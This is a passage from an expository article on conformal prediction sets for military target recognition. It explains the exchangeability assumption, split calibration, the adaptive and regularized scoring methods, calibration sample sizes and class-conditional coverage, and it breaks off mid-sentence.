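# Conformal prediction sets for target recognition and their exchangeability assumption

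## Target recognizers and the idea of a prediction set

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns a trained model's scores into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the set will contain the right one. If a user asks for 90%, the sets will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, averaged over many cases. The method works with any model and doesn't require knowing how the data arose, but it does assume exchangeability, which means roughly that the labelled examples used to calibrate the sets and the cases that come later were equally likely to have arrived in any order. In military target recognition, the method gives an operator a short list such as "T-72 or T-62", whereas a conventional system would name one tank and attach a confidence figure that may be unreliable.

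### From sensor image to label

A target recognizer is a trained model that assigns a detected object in sensor data to one of a fixed list of labels. Engineers call this automatic target recognition (ATR), or aided target recognition when they want to stress that a person stays in the decision loop. The textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes the usual design. The recognizer takes in an image, which is a grid of pixel values from an infrared camera, radar or other sensor, and ancillary data such as the aircraft's position, its altitude and the laser range to the object. A first stage searches the image for anything that stands out from the background. A second stage, the classifier, rejects objects that merely resemble targets and labels the rest. The recognizer then outputs a target report, which gives at least each object's location in the image and on the map,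 its categories, and a probability estimate for them.

The list of labels never includes every type of vehicle. The programme's funder generally chooses the targets of interest, and designers may add an "other" label for everything else. At a given level of detail, the labels are mutually exclusive, so an object can be a T-72 or a T-62 but not both.

Much of the research concerns synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from many points along a flight path into one image and works at night and through cloud. *Multinomial Pattern Matching* (Richards, 2020), a presentation from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, divides a typical radar recognizer into four steps. A "cuer" picks out promising regions, an "indexer" proposes a vehicle type and orientation for each, and an "identifier" scores how well the image matches each proposal. Confidence assessment then converts the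 scores into a probability for every type on the list. These probabilities are hard to estimate well because a vehicle's radar signature changes strongly with small changes in viewing angle, and because defence developers usually have few images, often badly labelled, and face an adversary with reasons to mislead them.

### Why the softmax score is not a reliable probability

In a recognizer built on a neural network, the confidence figure normally comes from the softmax function. The network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each of the $K$ labels on its list, and softmax converts these into

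$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}.$$

The results are positive and add up to one, as probabilities do, but this is true for any raw scores, even those of an untrained network. The formula doesn't ensure that nine in ten objects with a score of 0.9 are labelled correctly. If a vehicle is missing from the list, every listed label is wrong, but the scores must still add up to one over those labels, so one of them can still get 0.99.

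*Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks* (Lee and Kim, 2025) measured how far softmax scores differ from actual accuracy on MSTAR, a widely used collection of radar images of military ground vehicles. Lee and Kim trained three networks on images from one downward viewing angle and tested them on images from other angles. Their main measure was the expected calibration error, for which a perfect score is zero. To compute it, the test images are grouped into bands by the network's confidence. The error is the average gap between each band's average confidence and its share of correct labels, weighted by the number of images in the band.

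| Network | Correct on validation images | Correct on test images | Calibration error | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional | 100% | 97.9% | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.3% | 92.8% | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| All-convolutional | 98.6% | 76.4% | 0.183 | 0.169 |

So softmax scores are sometimes close to accurate. The first network's confidence was off by about one percentage point on average, while the third network's was off by eighteen, mostly through overconfidence. But before deployment a developer would have seen only the validation column, where the three networks look much alike. The common repair, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by a single number that the developer fits on held-out images. It hardly improved the worst network and doubled the calibration error of the best one. The best network had labelled every validation image correctly,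 so the fitting procedure pushed its confidence higher still. The third network's 76.4% accuracy on the test images depends partly on when training stopped, since it had scored 93.3% one pass through the training data earlier. A developer without the test labels could not have known that either.

The need for a trustworthy measure of confidence predates these networks. In *An informative confidence metric for ATR*, written at Sandia, Richards, Bow and Bray (2003) observed that most researchers had concentrated on detecting and identifying targets. They argued that an image analyst also needs a reliability estimate with every declaration, and that this need had "generally been overlooked or ignored". They proposed a measure of confidence in both the declared target and its competitors, and showed that recognizers which seem similar can differ fundamentally in whether they identify anything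 with high confidence. In April 2023, Richards still described the matter as "understudied, underdeveloped, and often-neglected" in *Confidence Assessment for Automatic Target Recognition*. He attributed this partly to the difficulty of the calculation and partly to a lack of careful thought about what confidence should represent. Both papers' complaints of neglect introduce a remedy of Richards's own, so readers should perhaps discount them a little. But his second explanation seems right, and conformal prediction helps with that problem by tying confidence to a frequency that anyone with labelled data can count.

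### Reporting a set of labels

A prediction set is the list of labels that the system reports as possible for one object. Suppose a recognizer is given an image of a tank in poor light and produces softmax scores of 0.55 for T-72, 0.38 for T-62 and 0.04 for BMP-2 (an infantry fighting vehicle), with the remaining 0.03 spread over other labels. A conventional system reports "T-72, 55%". A conformal system with a cut-off of 0.10 reports {T-72, T-62}. On a sharp image of the same tank the set might shrink to {T-72}, and through smoke it might grow to five labels. The cut-off comes from a calibration set of labelled examples that the developer keeps out of training, and from a nonconformity score, a number that is higher the worse a label fits an image according to the model.

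Recognizers can also handle doubt by declaring nothing. In an experiment that Richards reports in the 2020 presentation, a recognizer trained on simulated images of four vehicles was tested on real radar images of the same vehicles. It declared a type for 52% of the images, and 89% of those declarations were correct. For the other 48%, the operator would have learned nothing about the type. In such cases, a prediction set can still narrow down the type, for example to one of two tanks.

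The guarantee concerns coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the true label. The user first chooses an error rate $\alpha$, the share of misses that the user will accept, such as 0.1. Write $X_{n+1}$ for the image of a new object, $Y_{n+1}$ for its true label, $C(X_{n+1})$ for the prediction set and $n$ for the number of calibration examples. Conformal prediction then ensures that

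$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

In words, the chance that the set contains the true label is at least the target coverage, here 90%. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026) prove this in the textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* for any trained model, even a very bad one, and any number of calibration examples. A poor recognizer needs larger sets to reach 90%. A system that always reported every label on its list would have perfect coverage for listed vehicles but be useless, so a claim of 90% coverage means little unless the size of the sets is also known.

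Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026) point out in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* that the coverage probability is taken over everything random in the procedure, the calibration examples as well as the new case. The 90% therefore describes how often the procedure's sets contain the true class over many uses, not the probability that the set for this smoke-covered vehicle does.

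### Exchangeability

The proof rests on one assumption about the data. Let $Z_i = (X_i, Y_i)$ be the $i$-th image with its true label, where the first $n$ pairs form the calibration set and the last is the new case. The sequence is exchangeable if, for every reordering $\sigma$ of the numbers $1, \dots, n+1$,

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_{n+1}) \overset{d}{=} (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n+1)}),$$

where the sign in the middle means "has the same joint probability distribution as". Someone who received the pairs without their numbering would have no grounds for guessing which one was the new case.

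Suppose we have 99 calibration examples and one new object, and we rank the nonconformity scores of their 100 true labels from lowest to highest. If the data are exchangeable and no two scores tie, the new object's score is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places. It has exactly a 10% chance of being among the ten highest, so a threshold that excludes those ten places misses the true label 10% of the time. This result does not depend on where the scores came from or whether they are accurate as probabilities.

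Most of machine learning makes a stronger assumption, that the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that each example is a separate draw from one fixed distribution, and no draw affects another. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data may not be independent. Suppose an urn holds three red balls and two white ones, and we draw two without replacement. The chance of red then white is $\frac{3}{5} \times \frac{2}{4} = \frac{3}{10}$, and the chance of white then red is $\frac{2}{5} \times \frac{3}{4}$, also $\frac{3}{10}$. Order makes no difference, so the draws are exchangeable. But they are not independent, because a red ball on the first draw lowers the chance of red on the second from $\frac{3}{5}$ to $\frac{2}{4}$.

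A developer who pools all available images and splits them at random into a calibration set and a test set draws without replacement, which makes the two sets exchangeable by construction. Coverage on the test set should therefore be close to the target level for any recognizer. Such a result confirms that the developer wrote the software correctly, but it is not evidence about images from elsewhere.

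If a thermal camera reads two degrees too warm on every image, both in calibration and on the mission, the error does not break exchangeability, because it is the same whatever order the images come in. If the camera instead drifts and reads a little warmer with each hour of use, the last image follows a different distribution from the first. Exchangeability then fails, since, as Angelopoulos and colleagues note, the members of an exchangeable sequence must all have the same distribution. If the developer calibrated on the early hours, the ranking argument no longer applies to the late ones, and true labels may land among the highest scores much more often than one time in ten.

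The drifting camera is an example of distribution shift, which means any difference between the data used for calibration and the data met in use. Tibshirani and colleagues describe conformal prediction as a test of exchangeability, which helps explain the effect of a shift. The method attaches each candidate label to the new image in turn, tests whether the completed sequence still looks exchangeable, and keeps the labels that pass. If the sequence is exchangeable, the true label fails this test with probability at most $\alpha$. After a shift, the true label can fail because the new image differs from the calibration images, and the set may then omit the correct answer without any visible sign of the error.

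Target recognition engineers have long known this in a looser form. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a measured probability "is only a measure of performance in a controlled experiment", and it predicts future performance only as far as the future data resemble the data already processed. Conformal prediction has the same limit, and exchangeability defines the required resemblance exactly. Conformal prediction would probably also have failed with the third network in Lee and Kim's experiment. A threshold set on validation images, where the network was right 98.6% of the time, would very likely have admitted too few labels on test images, where it was right only 76.4% of the time.

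### Origin and military use

Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik described an early form of conformal prediction in 1998. Tibshirani and colleagues date the literature from a 1999 paper by Vovk, Gammerman and Craig Saunders. The first versions had to refit the model for every candidate label of every new case. In 2002 Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split conformal prediction, the version that suits a large neural network. It trains the model once and sets one threshold from a separate calibration set. Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer brought the theory together in the 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*.

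Radar target recognizers are in wide operational use, according to Richards's 2020 presentation, but the public work that applies conformal prediction to military imagery is research. *The Uncertain Object* (Copley, Finlay and Hiett, 2024) applies the method to models that detect objects in aerial and satellite images. These models are used for surveillance and reconnaissance, where their output goes to a human interpreter, and not for guiding weapons. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public account of a fielded weapon that uses conformal prediction sets. This is weak evidence that none exists, since armed forces seldom publish how their recognizers work. Without a public operational record, anyone judging a claimed guarantee has to rely on the mathematics and on trials with recorded data.

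## Calibrating prediction sets step by step

Split conformal prediction adds one number to a trained recognizer, the threshold on the nonconformity score. The developer can compute it with a few lines of code, without changing the recognizer.

### From held-out images to a threshold

First, the developer sets aside $n$ labelled images as the calibration set and trains the recognizer on the rest. A network usually fits its training images better than new ones, so calibrating on training images would give scores that are too low and sets that are too small. Other choices must also be made without the calibration set. If a developer compares two networks on it and keeps the better one, the guarantee no longer holds, as Angelopoulos and colleagues point out in their textbook. Temperature scaling on the calibration set breaks this rule too, though the harm can be small. In *Uncertainty Sets for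 Image Classifiers Using Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2020) fitted the temperature on the same 20,000 images that they used to set the threshold, and their sets still covered 90.0% of test images against a target of 90%.

Second, the developer runs the recognizer on each calibration image and computes a nonconformity score for the true label. The simplest choice is one minus the softmax score:

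$$s(x,y) = 1 - p_y(x), \qquad S_i = s(X_i, Y_i).$$

If the network gave the true label 0.95, the score is 0.05. If it gave the true label only 0.10, the score is 0.90.

Third, the developer sorts the $n$ scores from lowest to highest and takes the $k$-th smallest as the threshold $\hat q$, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

Fourth, for each new image in use, the system computes the score of every label on the list and reports those at or below the threshold:

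$$C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\} = \{y : p_y(x) \ge 1-\hat q\}.$$

In an invented example, a recognizer has five labels: tank, armoured carrier, military truck, civilian truck and bus. The developer has 199 calibration images and chooses an error rate of 0.10. Then $k = 200 \times 0.9 = 180$, so the threshold is the 180th smallest score. If that score is 0.82, the set includes every label with a softmax score of at least 0.18. A new image shows a truck, but the recognizer's scores don't clearly favour military or civilian.

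| Label | Softmax score | Nonconformity score | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military truck | 0.46 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Civilian truck | 0.41 | 0.59 | Yes |
| Bus | 0.07 | 0.93 | No |
| Tank | 0.04 | 0.96 | No |
| Armoured carrier | 0.02 | 0.98 | No |

The system reports {military truck, civilian truck}. The 90% guarantee comes from the position of the threshold among the calibration scores, not from the sum of the two softmax scores, which is 0.87. The guarantee applies only to objects that the system has already detected. Controlling how many objects the detector misses requires a separate calibration.

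### Why the sets reach their target

Let $S_{n+1} = s(X_{n+1}, Y_{n+1})$ be the score of the new object's true label. We can't compute this score when the system is in use, because the true label is unknown, but the proof uses only its rank. Let $S_{(k)}$ be the $k$-th smallest calibration score, and assume that $k \le n$ and, for the moment, that no two scores tie.

1. By the definition of the set, it contains the true label exactly when $S_{n+1} \le S_{(k)}$.
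2. This happens exactly when $S_{n+1}$ is among the $k$ smallest of all $n+1$ scores. If it is, at most $k-1$ calibration scores lie below it, so the threshold lies above it. If it isn't, at least $k$ calibration scores lie below it, and so does the threshold.
3. This step uses exchangeability. If the $n+1$ pairs of image and label are exchangeable, their scores are too, because the same fixed formula produces each score from its own pair. The new score is therefore equally likely to hold any of the $n+1$ ranks, and it is among the $k$ smallest with probability $k/(n+1)$.
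4. Since $k$ is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ rounded up, $k/(n+1)$ is at least $1-\alpha$.

Put together,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) = \mathbb{P}\big(S_{n+1} \le S_{(k)}\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

For the five-label recognizer this is 180/200, exactly 90%. Of the four steps, all but the third are arithmetic and hold for any data, so disputes about whether a claimed guarantee applies are nearly always about the third. That step also requires the same fixed formula to score every image, which is why calibration images must stay out of training. If only some of the ranked images had influenced the formula, the scores would no longer be comparable.

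Rounding up can raise coverage above the target by at most $1/(n+1)$. Ties can raise it further, for instance when the computer rounds a network's softmax scores for many images to exactly 1. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, suggest adding a little random noise to the scores to break ties.

The formula uses $n+1$ because the new object is ranked with the calibration images. This matters when there are few images. With 20 calibration images and a 90% target, the correct threshold is the 19th smallest score, which gives coverage of 19/21, or 90.5%. Taking 90% of 20 instead would select the 18th smallest score and reduce coverage to 18/21, or 86%.

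Published versions of the procedure contain errors that are easy to copy. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (Romano, Sesia and Candès, 2020) prints an algorithm that uses the $k$-th "largest" calibration score, but the guarantee requires the $k$-th smallest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues make the same error in their algorithm, though their proof correctly uses the $k$-th smallest. In the five-label example, the 180th largest of 199 scores is the 20th smallest, so coverage would be 10%. A misplaced bracket in one code sample in Angelopoulos and Bates selects the largest calibration score, which would give 99.5% coverage. Sorting the scores in ascending order and taking the 180th avoids both errors. To catch others, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend randomly splitting the labelled data into calibration and test images at least 100 times and comparing the average coverage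 with the target.

### Set size as a measure of efficiency

Since good and bad recognizers reach the same coverage, statisticians compare them by the average number of labels per set and call the one with smaller sets more efficient. If the score were pure random noise, each of the five labels would enter the set 90% of the time, so the average set would have 4.5 labels. A supplier who reports 90% coverage with an average of 4.3 labels has therefore delivered a recognizer barely better than random noise, whereas an average of 1.4 labels at the same coverage would make it useful.

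The average set size doesn't show how much sizes vary, so Angelopoulos and Bates advise plotting how often each size occurs. A wide spread is generally a good sign, because it means the system treats some images as easier than others. A developer must still check against labelled data that the large sets go to the hard images.

Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, give set size a firmer theoretical basis. They score a set by adding one point for each label it contains and $1/\lambda$ points if it misses the true label, so lower scores are better. The best set under this rule contains every label whose probability is at least $\lambda$. If the softmax scores in the five-label example were accurate probabilities, the cut-off of 0.18 would therefore suit a user who thinks one miss is as bad as 5.6 extra labels. Zhang and Bates then measure the value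 of additional input data by how much it shrinks the average set. In a synthetic example, two inputs carried almost the same amount of information about the label, as measured by Shannon mutual information, the standard measure. But one shrank the sets more when the target coverage was above about 60%, and the other shrank them more at lower targets. A developer choosing between two sensors should therefore compare set sizes at the coverage the system will actually use.

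If the softmax scores equal the true probabilities, the plain score, one minus softmax, gives the smallest possible average set size for its marginal coverage, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show in their textbook. But it applies a single cut-off to every image, and Romano and colleagues observed that this makes coverage uneven between easy and hard images, even when the network has learned the correct probabilities. When an image is easy, one label has nearly all the probability and the set almost always contains the true label. Hard images spread the probability over many labels, several of which may fall just short of the cut-off, so the set omits the true label more often than the target allows.

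### Adaptive prediction sets

Romano and colleagues designed adaptive prediction sets (APS) to even this out. (Adaptive conformal inference is a different method, which updates the threshold during use.) They began with an imaginary forecaster who knows the true probability of every label for every image. To reach 90% coverage on an image, this forecaster would add labels from most to least probable until their total probability reached 90%. A real network's probabilities are unreliable, so stopping at a total of 0.90 might give too little coverage. APS still adds up the network's probabilities in this order, but it uses the calibration set to choose the total at which to stop.

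Let $p_{(1)}(x) \ge p_{(2)}(x) \ge \dots$ be the softmax scores for image $x$ in descending order, let $r$ be the position of label $y$ in that order, and let $U$ be a random number between 0 and 1, drawn afresh for each image. The APS score is

$$s_{\text{APS}}(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{r-1} p_{(j)}(x) + U\, p_{(r)}(x).$$

The score for a label $y$ is the total probability of all labels ranked above it, plus a random part of the probability of $y$ itself. The remaining steps are the same as before. We compute this score for the true label of each calibration image, take the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, and include every label whose score is at or below it. The same proof applies because it does not depend on the formula for the score.

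Suppose the APS threshold for the five-label recognizer is 0.92. In the truck image, the score of "military truck" is at most 0.46 and that of "civilian truck" at most 0.87, so the prediction set includes both. The score of "bus" is $0.87 + 0.07U$, so the set includes it when $U$ is at most about 0.71. The score of "tank" is at least 0.94, so the set excludes it. The set therefore has three labels about 71% of the time and two otherwise.

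The random number allows the sets to achieve the target coverage exactly. If two labels would give 89% coverage on some kind of image and three would give 91%, choosing between them at random gives 90%. The random number changes the set by at most one label, and a developer can switch it off by fixing $U$ at 1 in calibration and in use, which makes the sets slightly larger. This is probably worthwhile for a military operator, because random sets could include the label "bus" the first time an image is processed and omit it the next.

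### The regularized form

APS can produce very large sets when the list of labels is long. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues traced this to the bottom of the list, where a network gives hundreds of labels tiny probabilities whose order is mostly chance. If the true label of even 5% of the calibration images sits somewhere in that tail, a 95% target forces the threshold up until the sets reach deep into it. Their remedy, regularized adaptive prediction sets (RAPS), adds a penalty for low rank:

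$$s_{\text{RAPS}}(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{r-1} p_{(j)}(x) + U\, p_{(r)}(x) + \lambda \max(0,\; r - k_{\text{reg}}).$$

The first $k_{\text{reg}}$ labels carry no penalty, and each later position adds another $\lambda$. (This $\lambda$ is unrelated to the one in Zhang and Bates's rule.) With $\lambda = 0$, the formula reduces to APS. With $k_{\text{reg}} = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the score of "bus" in the truck image becomes $0.97 + 0.07U$, so the label can't enter the prediction set unless the new threshold is at least 0.97. The penalty also applies to the calibration images, so coverage stays at the target.

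All three scoring methods came within about 0.1 percentage points of the 90% target on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs with 1,000 labels. Their average number of labels per set differed greatly.

| Network | Top label correct | APS | RAPS | One minus softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-101 | 79.3% | 19.9 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 10.4 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 16.1 | 4.4 | 3.6 |
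| Inception | 69.5% | 88.8 | 5.2 | 4.1 |

The plain score gave the smallest sets throughout, as the theory would suggest, but it did so by leaving most hard images uncovered. With ResNet-152, it covered practically every image whose true label the network ranked first, 23% of those whose true label ranked fourth to sixth, and none whose true label ranked lower. APS covered 95% of images whose true label ranked first, 68% for ranks four to six and 63% for ranks seven to ten. RAPS falls between the two, depending on the penalty. A light penalty ($\lambda = 0.01$, with $k_{\text{reg}} = 5$) covered 70% of the images whose true label ranked fourth to sixth, using an average of 9.7 labels for them, compared with 31.7 for APS. A heavy penalty ($\lambda = 1$) limited every set to five labels and covered none of the images whose true label ranked below sixth.

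Tuning $\lambda$ and $k_{\text{reg}}$ requires separate images, because choosing these parameters on the calibration set would invalidate the third step of the proof. The ImageNet experiments used 10,000 images, although about 1,000 were enough. Few military collections can spare that many. With five labels there is also no long tail to suppress, so RAPS would probably improve on APS much less than it did on ImageNet. RAPS seems better suited to recognizers that distinguish dozens or hundreds of vehicle types.

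### Why a set can be empty

A prediction set can be empty, because the procedure does not guarantee that any label passes the threshold. In the five-label example with the plain score, every set has at least one label, because the largest of five softmax scores is always at least 0.20, which is above the cut-off of 0.18. A more accurate recognizer can produce empty sets. If it gives the true label a softmax score of at least 0.97 on 95% of the calibration images, the threshold for 90% coverage is at most 0.03, and only labels with a softmax score of 0.97 or more can enter the set. An image scored 0.55 tank and 0.45 carrier then gets an empty set.

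Prediction sets can be empty when the recognizer's accuracy exceeds the target coverage. If a recognizer is right 98% of the time and the user asks for 90%, the smallest sets that meet the request must leave out the true label for some images that the recognizer classified correctly. The plain score produces empty sets for the most doubtful images, while APS produces them for the most confident ones. An image scored 0.97 tank has an APS score of $0.97U$ for its first label, which exceeds a threshold of 0.92 about 5% of the time and leaves the set empty. Even the imaginary forecaster who knows the true probabilities produces empty sets in this way. In an example from Romano and colleagues, the most probable label has a probability of 0.6 and the target is 50%, so the forecaster returns an empty set with probability $(0.6-0.5)/0.6$, or one in six.

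An empty set therefore doesn't mean that the object is of an unknown type, although an operator could easily read it that way. The usual fix is to always report at least the top label. Adding a label can only raise coverage, so the guarantee still holds. Angelopoulos and Bates build this fix into their version of APS, which uses no random number and includes the label that brings the running total to or past the threshold. At the same threshold of 0.92, that rule would give the truck image three labels and the clear tank image one. If a developer sees many empty sets, it may be better to ask for higher coverage, since the recognizer can evidently provide it with only slightly larger sets.

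### How many calibration images are enough

Higher coverage needs more calibration images. The $k$-th smallest of $n$ scores exists only if $k$ is no larger than $n$, which works out as

$$n \ge \frac{1}{\alpha} - 1.$$

An error rate of 0.1 requires at least 9 calibration images, 0.01 requires 99 and 0.001 requires 999. With fewer, the threshold becomes infinite and every prediction set contains every class. The guarantee still holds, but the sets are useless. A developer who wants a separate threshold for each class needs the minimum number of images for each one. At exactly the minimum, the threshold is the highest calibration score, so a single mislabeled image can determine it.

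The minimum is also far too small for reliable results. The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets, but a fielded system uses only one of them. If its 199 images happened to be easy, the threshold will be too low for every object the system classifies. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) calls this bad calibration and notes that the standard guarantee controls only mean coverage, not how often an unlucky calibration set gives coverage well below that mean.

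For independent draws and scores without ties, the spread has an exact formula. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that a new object's true label scores at or below $t$. Once the developer has fixed the threshold, coverage on all future objects is $F(S_{(k)})$. Applying $F$ to the calibration scores turns them into $n$ independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the recognizer. The $k$-th smallest of $n$ such numbers follows a Beta distribution, a standard family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1:

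$$\text{coverage given the calibration set} \sim \text{Beta}(k,\; n+1-k).$$

In the five-label example, true coverage follows a Beta(180, 20) distribution, with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.1/201}$, or about 2.1 percentage points. Slightly under half of all possible calibration sets would result in true coverage below 90%. The table shows how the spread narrows with larger calibration sets at the same target.

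| Calibration images | Standard deviation of coverage | One calibration set in twenty gives less than |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 points | 71.7% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 84.7% |
| 199 | 2.1 points | 86.3% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | 88.4% |

Angelopoulos and Bates conclude that about 1,000 calibration images are enough for most purposes. *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) recommends the same number for a target coverage of 90%, since about 96% of calibration sets of that size give coverage between 88% and 92%. Halving this spread takes four times as many images.

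A developer who can't get more images can protect against low coverage by using larger sets. In their textbook, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe running the same procedure at a stricter error rate, chosen from the Beta distribution so that coverage has only a small probability of falling below the real target. For the five-label recognizer, using the 187th smallest score instead of the 180th would keep coverage at 90% or more for at least 95% of calibration sets and raise average coverage to 93.5%. This guarantee seems more suitable than one about average coverage for a system that will be calibrated once and then used for years.

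Developers can also use the cross-validation method of Romano and colleagues, which doesn't require setting images aside. The developer divides the data into several parts, trains one network without each part in turn, and scores each image with the network that did not see it. Every image is then used for both training and calibration. However, the proven minimum coverage is much lower. For a 90% target, it is 80% when each part is a single image, and lower with fewer, larger parts. Coverage in their experiments was typically at or above the target, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

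The Beta formula requires independence, not just exchangeability, and military data are often not independent. If the 199 images are successive frames of ten vehicles, they contain much less information than images from 199 separate encounters. The true spread is then probably wider than 2.1 points, and the number of vehicles is a better basis for estimating it than the number of frames.

Tests of a calibrated system must also allow for chance in the test images. According to *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022), the share of a finite test set that the prediction sets cover follows a Beta-Binomial distribution, which accounts for random variation in both the calibration set and the test set. Marques F. (2023), in *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, showed that if the data are exchangeable, the exact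 distribution for a given number of test images depends only on the chosen error rate and the number of calibration images, not on the recognizer or the kind of data. With 199 calibration images and 100 test images, the standard deviation is 3.7 points, so a measured coverage of 85% or 95% would not prove that the system performs below or above its target.

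## What the coverage guarantee leaves out

Coverage is an average over everything the system classifies, so for some groups of objects, most prediction sets can omit the true class. This can happen even if exchangeability holds throughout the system's use and the calibration set is large enough to put true coverage at almost exactly 90%.

### Coverage of each class

Statisticians call this average marginal coverage. Suppose 90% of the objects a system meets are military vehicles and 10% are civilian trucks. If the sets contain the true label for 95% of the military vehicles but only 45% of the trucks, overall coverage is

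$$0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.45 = 0.855 + 0.045 = 0.90.$$

The 90% guarantee holds even though the prediction sets for more than half of the civilian trucks omit "civilian truck". The rarer a class is, the less its failures affect overall coverage. If a class makes up 1% of cases and its sets never include the correct label, overall coverage still reaches 90% as long as the other classes average 91%. Overall coverage also depends on the mix of classes, so it would fall if civilian trucks became more common.

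Coverage can fall below the target for rare classes because a single threshold serves every class, and the common classes supply most of the scores that determine it. Rare classes also tend to have fewer training images, so the recognizer gives their true labels worse scores. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) describes the under-coverage of hard and rare classes as systematic. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found under-coverage in photographs of seven skin conditions. Overall coverage met the target, but coverage was above the target only for the common mole and below it for the other six conditions, including melanoma. A target recognizer trained mostly on military vehicles would probably under-cover civilian vehicles in the same way.

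The remedy is class-conditional calibration, which gives each label its own threshold. For each label $y$, the developer takes only the $n_y$ calibration images whose true label is $y$ and sets the threshold $\hat q_y$ at the $\lceil (n_y+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest of their scores. The system doesn't know the class of a new object, so it compares each candidate label with that label's own threshold:

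$$C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q_y\}.$$

If the new object is in fact a civilian truck, it is exchangeable with the civilian trucks in the calibration set. The ranking argument then applies within that class and gives

$$\mathbb{P}\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1}) \mid Y_{n+1} = y\big) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every label } y.$$

The drawback is that each class now needs at least 19 calibration images of its own at 95% coverage. A label with fewer is included in every prediction set, whatever the image shows. The table applies this to the invented five-label recognizer, with its 199 calibration images divided unevenly among the labels.

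| Label | Calibration images | Threshold for 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | 70 | 68th smallest score |
| Armoured carrier | 55 | 54th |
| Military truck | 40 | 39th |
| Civilian truck | 22 | 22nd, the highest |
| Bus | 12 | None: "bus" enters every set |

A label that appears in every set gives operators no information, and they would soon learn to ignore it. The threshold for civilian trucks is finite but unreliable. If the images are independent, the Beta formula implies that true coverage of civilian trucks would fall below 87% for one calibration set in twenty.

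In published collections, class-conditional calibration can quickly run out of data. In *Monte Carlo conformal prediction for quantifying uncertainty in radio galaxy classification*, Walls, Barry and colleagues (2026) sorted 1,256 galaxy images into two common types and a rare hybrid type with 34 examples. They decided against class-conditional calibration because it makes sets significantly larger for the same number of calibration images, and they had few. Their calibration set held only about four hybrids. A separate threshold needs seven at the 87% coverage they eventually chose, so every prediction set would have included "hybrid". Class-conditional calibration does keep the marginal guarantee, although Walls and colleagues write that it does not. If coverage is at least 95% in every class, the average over classes is at least 95% too, as Malz, Ashton and Colombo (2025) note in *Classification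 uncertainty for transient gravitational-wave noise artefacts with optimised conformal prediction*.

The problem becomes severe when there are many labels. In the plant and wildlife collections Pl@ntNet-300K and iNaturalist-2018, the median class has three and two held-out examples respectively, according to *Predicted Class Correction*. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) describes a choice between small sets that often miss rare classes and extremely large sets that include them, and proposes thresholds between the one shared by all classes and the separate one for each class. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) describes an earlier method that pools classes with similar score distributions. *Predicted Class Correction* estimates thresholds for classes with no calibration images from the classes that have some.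 On ImageNet, this raised coverage of the worst-covered classes without calibration images by 5.8 percentage points at the same average set size, with an uncertainty interval from 0.6 to 11.0 points. None of these methods keeps the full guarantee for each class, because using a threshold estimated from tanks for trucks relies on the two classes having similar scores.

A developer can also pool classes openly and accept a guarantee for the group. Class-conditional calibration is a special case of Mondrian conformal prediction, which divides cases into non-overlapping groups by true label, an image feature, or both, and calibrates each group separately. Merging "civilian truck" and "bus" into one group of 34 images would give a usable threshold and 95% coverage on average across civilian vehicles, but it would not guarantee 95% coverage for buses alone. Dividing each group further, into day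 and night for example, would double the number of groups that need enough calibration images.

### Why a single label does not carry the stated rate

Operators are likely to trust a set with one label most, since it looks like a definite answer. But the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to these sets separately. Suppose 80% of a system's sets contain one label, which is correct 88% of the time, and the other 20% include the correct label 98% of the time. Overall coverage is $0.80 \times 0.88 + 0.20 \times 0.98 = 0.90$, which satisfies a 90% guarantee, but an operator who acts on single labels is wrong 12% of the time.

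The effect is easiest to see with only two labels. As *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) points out, a set with both labels is then always correct and an empty set is always wrong. All other errors must fall on the single-label sets. If the overall error rate is exactly $\alpha$, this gives

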